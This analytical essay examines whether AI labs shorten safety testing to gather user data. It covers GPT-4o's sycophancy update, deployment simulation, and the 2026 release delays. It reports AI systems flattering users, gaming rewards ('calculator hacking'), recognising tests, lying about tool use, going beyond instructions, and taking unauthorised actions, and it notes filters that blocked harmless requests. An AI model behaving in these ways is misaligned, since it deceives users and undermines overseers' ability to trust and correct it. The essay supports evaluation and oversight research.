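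An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w$$

Training favours the honest reply as long as $w$ is below a third. Above that, it favours the flattering reply, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest one.

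Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reported problem |
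| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research hadn't yet produced a test for new releases. The expert testers didn't specifically report sycophancy either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

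An OpenAI update had good scores, but a few experts had misgivings about it that they couldn't quantify. OpenAI launched it, citing users' favourable reaction in the A/B test, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

The release reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

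In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, even small ones.

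### Why the checks failed

Another week of the same tests would probably not have saved the update. The offline tests would still have measured other things, and a longer A/B test would have collected more approval from people who enjoyed being agreed with. (A much longer one might have caught users getting tired of it.)

The A/B test was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. A good score, like a high acceptance rate for Tab, mainly showed that training had improved the metric it targeted.

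So OpenAI mainly had the wrong tests, and then let user metrics outweigh the one warning it had. More testing could still have helped if OpenAI had used the time to investigate the experts' concerns. For instance, it could have given the old and new models a few hundred prompts in which people describe bad plans, and compared how often each model endorsed the plans.

The case therefore gives little support to the claim that labs cut tests to get user data sooner. OpenAI did not report skipping any planned test, and it already had plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User data instead did harm by distorting the model's training and then making the resulting model look good.

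Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, which called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published the obvious experiment of training the same update without the thumbs reward. The explanation is plausible, though, because Meta's assistant also learned bad habits when Meta trained it on heart reactions.

### When an update needs new tests

Labs' published safety frameworks mostly require new tests when a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but to incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Significant changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also trigger a review. If OpenAI finds a model is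 below the "High" risk threshold, its fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability.

This rule is somewhat circular, because a lab may have to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have jumped. OpenAI partly addresses this with automated tests that it can run often, and uses slower expert studies to confirm that the automated results are reliable. The framework gives more frequent releases as a reason for this approach.

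The April update to GPT-4o came out ten days after this version of the framework. It changed the model's personality, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests a jump in dangerous capabilities. The framework also excludes persuasion, because it covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A personality update therefore falls mainly under OpenAI's ordinary launch review, where the promises it made after withdrawing the April update apply.

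Labs also have duties under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code and California's law on frontier AI. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Further post-training that materially changes what the model can do can provide such a reason, as can a serious incident.

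OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, including when it releases an updated model. A model updated every five hours could go through more than 800 versions between the six-monthly decisions, so these lighter tests matter a lot for a product that learns continuously.

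This second framework is slightly more relevant to sycophancy because it includes harmful manipulation as a risk. But its definition of that risk focuses on threats such as influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic has moved away from tying its risk analysis to individual releases. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on Risk Reports that assess its models together with their safeguards. The policy's industry-wide recommendations allow a developer to cover a broad category of models with a single analysis instead of analyzing each release. In May, Anthropic also changed its approach to updating the risk analysis of individual models between regular reports, according to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026).

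A single analysis can cover many updates when the risk depends on a model's capabilities. If a lab can show that its safeguards would be adequate for a model considerably better at biology than the current one, it doesn't need a new argument for every small improvement. Sycophancy is harder to cover this way because a model can become more sycophantic without becoming more capable.

More frequent scheduled testing is not always better, at least when skilled people have to do it. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic reported finishing one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

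OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework and extend safeguards across training. The company was still using the existing framework in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. For models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

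OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These checks suit frequent updates better than a single test before launch because they happen while the model is changing. However, they are a response to agents that break out of their test environments, and it is unclear whether a modest personality update would count as a frontier run.

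### What public use can reveal

OpenAI argues that some problems only become clear through real use. Its tests for subtle matters such as tone will sometimes lag behind what it learns from users. For example, the company realised that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Someone writing a test before then could easily have treated flattery as a minor annoyance.

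The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument, since a weekend of public use exposed a problem that every earlier check had missed. But people in the A/B test had already used the same model. OpenAI may have needed better information from those people more than it needed millions more users. A few thousand volunteers who could explain what they disliked might have exposed the problem with far less harm, and the early trials OpenAI later promised could provide that kind of feedback.

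Even withdrawing a model quickly can't undo decisions people have already made on its advice. OpenAI says it tests extensively for the most severe risks before launch.

### Replaying old conversations

Since 2026, OpenAI has had a way to get some of the benefits of a public trial without exposing anyone to the new model. It replays old conversations with the new model in place of the old one. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the method:

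1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, using automated tools.
5. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
6. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

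The sample included about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of harmful content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with only 54% for the older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before.

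A less flattering comparison is with the simplest possible forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did little better overall:

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 20 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but their statistical test didn't support that prediction. They correctly point out that it did better in the cases a lab most needs to know about, where rates changed a lot. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in a group chosen because the rates changed, and before a release the lab doesn't know which kinds of misbehaviour will be in that group. The results on direction are more convincing, because a forecast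 of no change gives no direction.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. The method's best success involved the same behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later ran the simulation for that model, the search for new misbehaviour found it. The method can therefore detect a problem but badly misjudge how common it is.

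To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. The simulated environment accounted for most of the size of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

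Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from traditional evaluations. This partly addresses Lawrence Chan's worry about models recognising tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems, so it has another model imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI tried this on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, giving the imitating model information such as the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. Without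 the added information, the figure was 11.6%.

The method needs a lot of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some misbehaviour from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a lab needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

replies from each version. For a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, that is about 235,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million. An assistant with a billion conversations a week would still produce that failure about 100 times a week, so labs also need tests that deliberately try to provoke rare disasters.

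Simulation might well have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was common enough to become obvious within days. But the lab would have needed a grader that penalised flattery, or a search for new problems that flagged it. The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how weeks of agreement from the model affect someone making a bad decision.

This use of interaction data gives labs less reason to hurry. The conversations come from the previous model, so a lab with an existing assistant doesn't have to release the new one to get them. Automated replays are also much easier to repeat for every update than expert probing. But a lab with no users, or with a new kind of product, has no relevant conversations to replay. OpenAI's results come from successive chat models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden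 jump in a model's capabilities.

### Why outsiders can't run the same test

Outside evaluators generally can't see recent conversations, because they are private and labs usually can't share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether the WildChat log could serve as a substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public.

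WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. In the related experiments by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. When used to predict which of two models would do better, WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes deception harder to detect. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

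For agents, old chats are a poor substitute. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had finished. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Private data therefore gives the greatest advantage with agents, whose failures are the hardest to foresee.

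Labs could let outsiders work with the data on the labs' premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment. If such assessors could also see de-identified conversations, they could check a lab's forecasts against what happened after release. Without that access, outsiders have to trust the lab's account of the results, even if it publishes its forecasts in advance, as Williams and colleagues recommend.

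## What the release record shows about motives

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it released ChatGPT in November 2022 "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Labs seldom state a motive for a release so plainly, and this one closely resembles the claim that labs deploy models prematurely to collect interaction data.

But OpenAI mostly wanted feedback about faults. It invited users to report bad replies and mistakes by its content filter, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It was most interested in harmful replies in ordinary use and in risks it hadn't thought of. It also planned regular updates to fix known weaknesses, such as long-winded or made-up answers. So OpenAI wanted the public to help improve the model and to do some of the safety testing.

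OpenAI didn't expect much data either. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven interviewed the people behind ChatGPT and reported that nobody at the company was prepared for a hit. Staff thought of ChatGPT as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology. OpenAI can't have been racing to collect millions of conversations it didn't expect, though it may have valued a few thousand.

Competition may have mattered as well. According to a summary of the magazine article *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, chief executive Sam Altman pushed for the launch both to beat competitors and to observe real use, although some staff doubted that ChatGPT was ready. This account is secondhand and doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

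OpenAI's post doesn't give a testing time for ChatGPT, but OpenAI was testing a much stronger model, GPT-4, during the same months. GPT-4 got six months of testing, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and came out in March 2023, so ChatGPT launched in the middle of that period. OpenAI got its feedback from an older model while it finished testing its best one, so a lab can badly want user data without rushing its most dangerous model.

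### Bing, Bard and GPT-4o

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Neither company had a popular chatbot yet, so each had a lot to learn from early users. But Google let only trusted testers use Bard at first and didn't open it to the public until late March. It could have collected the testers' reactions without announcing anything, so it must have hurried the announcement for another reason, most likely to avoid seeming to have fallen behind.

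Bing's chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which also limited what it could learn from them. There are no good figures for how long either company tested its chatbot.

The record is much more detailed for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post interviewed three people familiar with the testing for a report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet it. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

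A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week was enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners, said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

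If a week was enough, GPT-4o's release was rushed but not premature. But the team's fallback plan shows how fixed the date was. If the tests had turned up something alarming, OpenAI would have kept the date and launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI published its full account of the safety work, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

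Nobody in the Post's report mentions user data. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to announce first. However, it also offered GPT-4o to free users, when its predecessor had been mainly for paying customers. This would make sense for a lab that wanted either data or market share.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models for safety from months to days. They said testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks it found. One current tester called this "reckless". Semafor (*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025) and Investing.com (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025)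 summarized the report.

The reported motive was competition. City AM wrote that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

Comparing six months with a few days overstates how much safety work OpenAI dropped, because GPT-4 was a bigger jump in capability than many later releases, and automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. But the staff who complained would have known about the automated tests and still thought they had too little time. The week of testing for GPT-4o also fits the trend toward shorter testing.

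The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks also faced high costs, which more time wouldn't fix. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder test of whether models can find unknown software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

Labs have begun to let outsiders start testing models earlier. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research but had set no terms. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, or about $4 million a week, to place evaluators inside the company. A lab that can spend this much can get more testing without moving its release date, though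 an evaluator who depends on the lab for that money may be reluctant to upset it.

### The delays of 2026

In 2026, both of these labs also held models back. At the start of April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected companies, including Apple and Nvidia, to help them strengthen their software against AI attacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The public did not get a version until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build those safeguards. In one recent test, Mythos had taken 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

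Anthropic still wanted to move fast. It tuned the filters conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). As a result, the filters blocked some of users' harmless requests. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to an older model. This shows how the fifth link can fail, because Anthropic saved time by releasing a more restricted product.

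In August, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and it added new safety practices. Anthropic argued that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two labs on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public.

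OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

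In this case, tests before release did change the decision. OpenAI gave up a product in the middle of a race, even though it expected the product to be a major improvement, especially at working without help. It probably lost little user data by doing so, because people had only just started using three other GPT-6 models. So the case shows that safety concerns can outweigh revenue and rivalry, but it's a poor test of whether they can outweigh a strong data motive.

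Anthropic also slowed down. By September it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such measures were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

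On November 30 Anthropic announced two further measures, which some headlines treated as one. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models remain available.

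Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial in a race" whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

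The release pause matters more for user data than the training delay does. Anthropic can keep collecting chats with its current models, but during the pause it gets no reactions from the general public to newer ones. A lab that urgently needed those reactions would have found the pause hard to accept.

Labs may go further and stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees at the two companies no longer think the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, which would leave the labs with no public reactions to their best models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might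 hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### What a failure now costs

These delays may have happened partly because a failed release now harms a lab more. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models, and the company suspended the models. Agencies in the department that imposed the block had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had shared findings about the models with the company, and Amazon's chief executive had discussed the issue with officials. Anthropic later restored access. A developer loses both revenue and data while its model is suspended, so even a lab that cared only about data has a reason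 to avoid a release that might lead to suspension.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit increases the legal risk of weak controls, but not specifically of early release, because the break-in happened during a test. Longer testing with the same weak controls would have given the agents more opportunities to break out.

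Business customers also want reassurance. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with new safeguards for companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a smarter model was no longer enough unless updates also addressed customers' concerns.

Investors don't seem to have punished caution so far. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend. Anthropic had also listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so a more cynical reading is that it waited to announce the release pause until it had raised the money. But it had announced pauses in training before the listing, when bad news could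 have hurt the price.

In the simple model of the release date, a lab tests for longer when failure would be more damaging, but the data motive still shortens testing by the same number of days. Labs may therefore still have cared about user data when they delayed releases in 2026, though whatever was pushing them to release early wasn't strong enough to prevent every delay.

### Who got the models first

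A lab may hurry a release to earn revenue, raise money, respond to a rival's launch or collect user data, so haste alone doesn't show which motive it had. If a lab is hurrying to collect data, it should release to consumers before businesses, because it normally can't train on business data. Labs with few users should also test the least, and labs should offer free access where they learn most from users' reactions.

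These are the releases where the order of access is clearest:

| Release | Who got access first | Could the lab train on their use by default? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The public, free | Yes |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Free users, subscribers and API customers | Only on consumers' use |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Selected companies | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Subscribers and API customers | Apparently not |
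| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Vetted partners | No |

ChatGPT fits the prediction less well than it seems to. OpenAI didn't require permission to train on API data until March 2023. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it could also have trained on data from business customers, so it didn't need to go to consumers first to get usable data.

The Mythos releases, by contrast, began with selected users. OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies. Both labs had an obvious security reason for choosing such users. They may also have wanted consumer data but decided that the danger was too great, so the order of release is only moderate evidence against a data motive.

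Fable 5 is stronger evidence. VKTR reported that Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks, and wouldn't use that data to train Claude. The promise might not cover all the data that consumers had separately allowed Anthropic to use. But if it means what it appears to, Anthropic hurried to release its best public model while giving up the most useful training data the model could have provided, so revenue and competition must have been enough to make it hurry.

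### Testing at labs with few users

A fair comparison between labs would need testing times for models of similar capability, but too few have been published. Those figures would be especially useful for xAI, which had strong financial backing and far fewer users than OpenAI.

OpenAI's own history allows a rougher comparison. When it began testing GPT-4 in 2022, it had no popular chatbot and much to learn from users. By the time of the GPT-4o update of April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so another week of chats would have added much less. Yet reported testing times fell from six months to a week or less. If the need for user data had been the main pressure on testing, that pressure should have eased as ChatGPT grew.

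Competition fits this history better, since OpenAI faced no successful rival chatbot in 2022 but several by 2025. Data could still explain part of the fall if OpenAI's newer products differed so much from the old ones that it had to start learning again. That might be true of agents, but hardly of GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into an assistant that people had already used for 18 months.

Anthropic also fits the prediction poorly. It had far fewer consumer chats than OpenAI when it kept Mythos from the public for two months. But it sells mainly to businesses and presents itself as the more cautious company, so its behaviour is weak evidence about other labs with few users. Anthropic has also loosened its rules under pressure. According to a February headline in TBPN Digest (2026), it cut back core safety commitments because of competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation.

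### Free access

Meta's AI characters are free and are among the products that user data has improved most. But nearly everything Meta offers consumers is free, because the company earns its money from advertising.

Agents for coding and other long tasks are a better test, because fresh user reactions should be most useful there. Yet Anthropic didn't offer Fable 5 free to everyone. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists access through professional and business subscriptions and the API, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Subscribers could use the model at no extra charge until June 22, about two weeks after the launch. That looks like a trial offer, and Anthropic says it didn't train on the sessions.

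Labs may have valued the data despite the high price. They are short of computing power, and paying consumers can supply training data too. Still, a lab could have collected a useful amount of data for little money. At those prices, a session with a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output costs $12.50, so a lab that gave away 50,000 such sessions would forgo at most $625,000 in revenue. Tencent improved its completion model with 50,000 examples, although these were much shorter.

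### What the silence about data can show

None of the leaks about short testing times gives user data as the reason. How much this counts against the claim depends on whether the sources would have known and said so. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that user data influenced a release date. If it did, there is a 30% chance that a leak would mention it, and if it didn't, no leak would. After a leak that doesn't mention data, the probability falls to

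$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times1}\approx41\%$$

If there were an 80% chance that a leak would mention it, the probability would fall to 17%.

The lower chance of a mention is probably more realistic, because most of the sources seem to have been people who test models or work on safety. They knew how many days they had, but not necessarily why executives had picked the date. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell from the inside what the company had promised or who was working on it. Sources may also blame "competition" without asking what the competitors are after, even if a lab wants to beat Google to market because the winner will collect more data.

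Companies' own statements are no easier to interpret. OpenAI could openly ask for feedback in 2022, when ChatGPT was a research preview, but a lab that said today that it had released a model early to collect people's chats would invite complaints about privacy and safety. Explanations for delays can also be selective. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or is forced into its choice by pressures that aren't obvious.

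Even published safety tests give only a partial view. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said labs' evaluations may not have reflected how they actually use their models, because they sometimes run them internally with safeguards switched off. "We can't trust them completely", he told reporters (Gioino, 2026). Outsiders who can't be sure how a lab tested a model are even less able to know why it stopped testing.

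Some of the record is evidence against a strong data motive, not just a lack of evidence for one. Google announced Bard weeks before the general public could use it, OpenAI's testing times fell as its supply of data grew, and Anthropic rushed out a model after saying it wouldn't train on the traffic. The record is still consistent with a weak data motive that shifted a launch by a day or two, with larger considerations otherwise determining the timing.

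Internal documents would be more informative than further leaks. The US antitrust case against Google revealed details of how its ranking systems depended on user data, which outsiders had been guessing about for years. California's suit could similarly put OpenAI's internal discussions before a court. But it concerns an attack during testing, so the lawyers may have no reason to ask how the company chose its launch dates.
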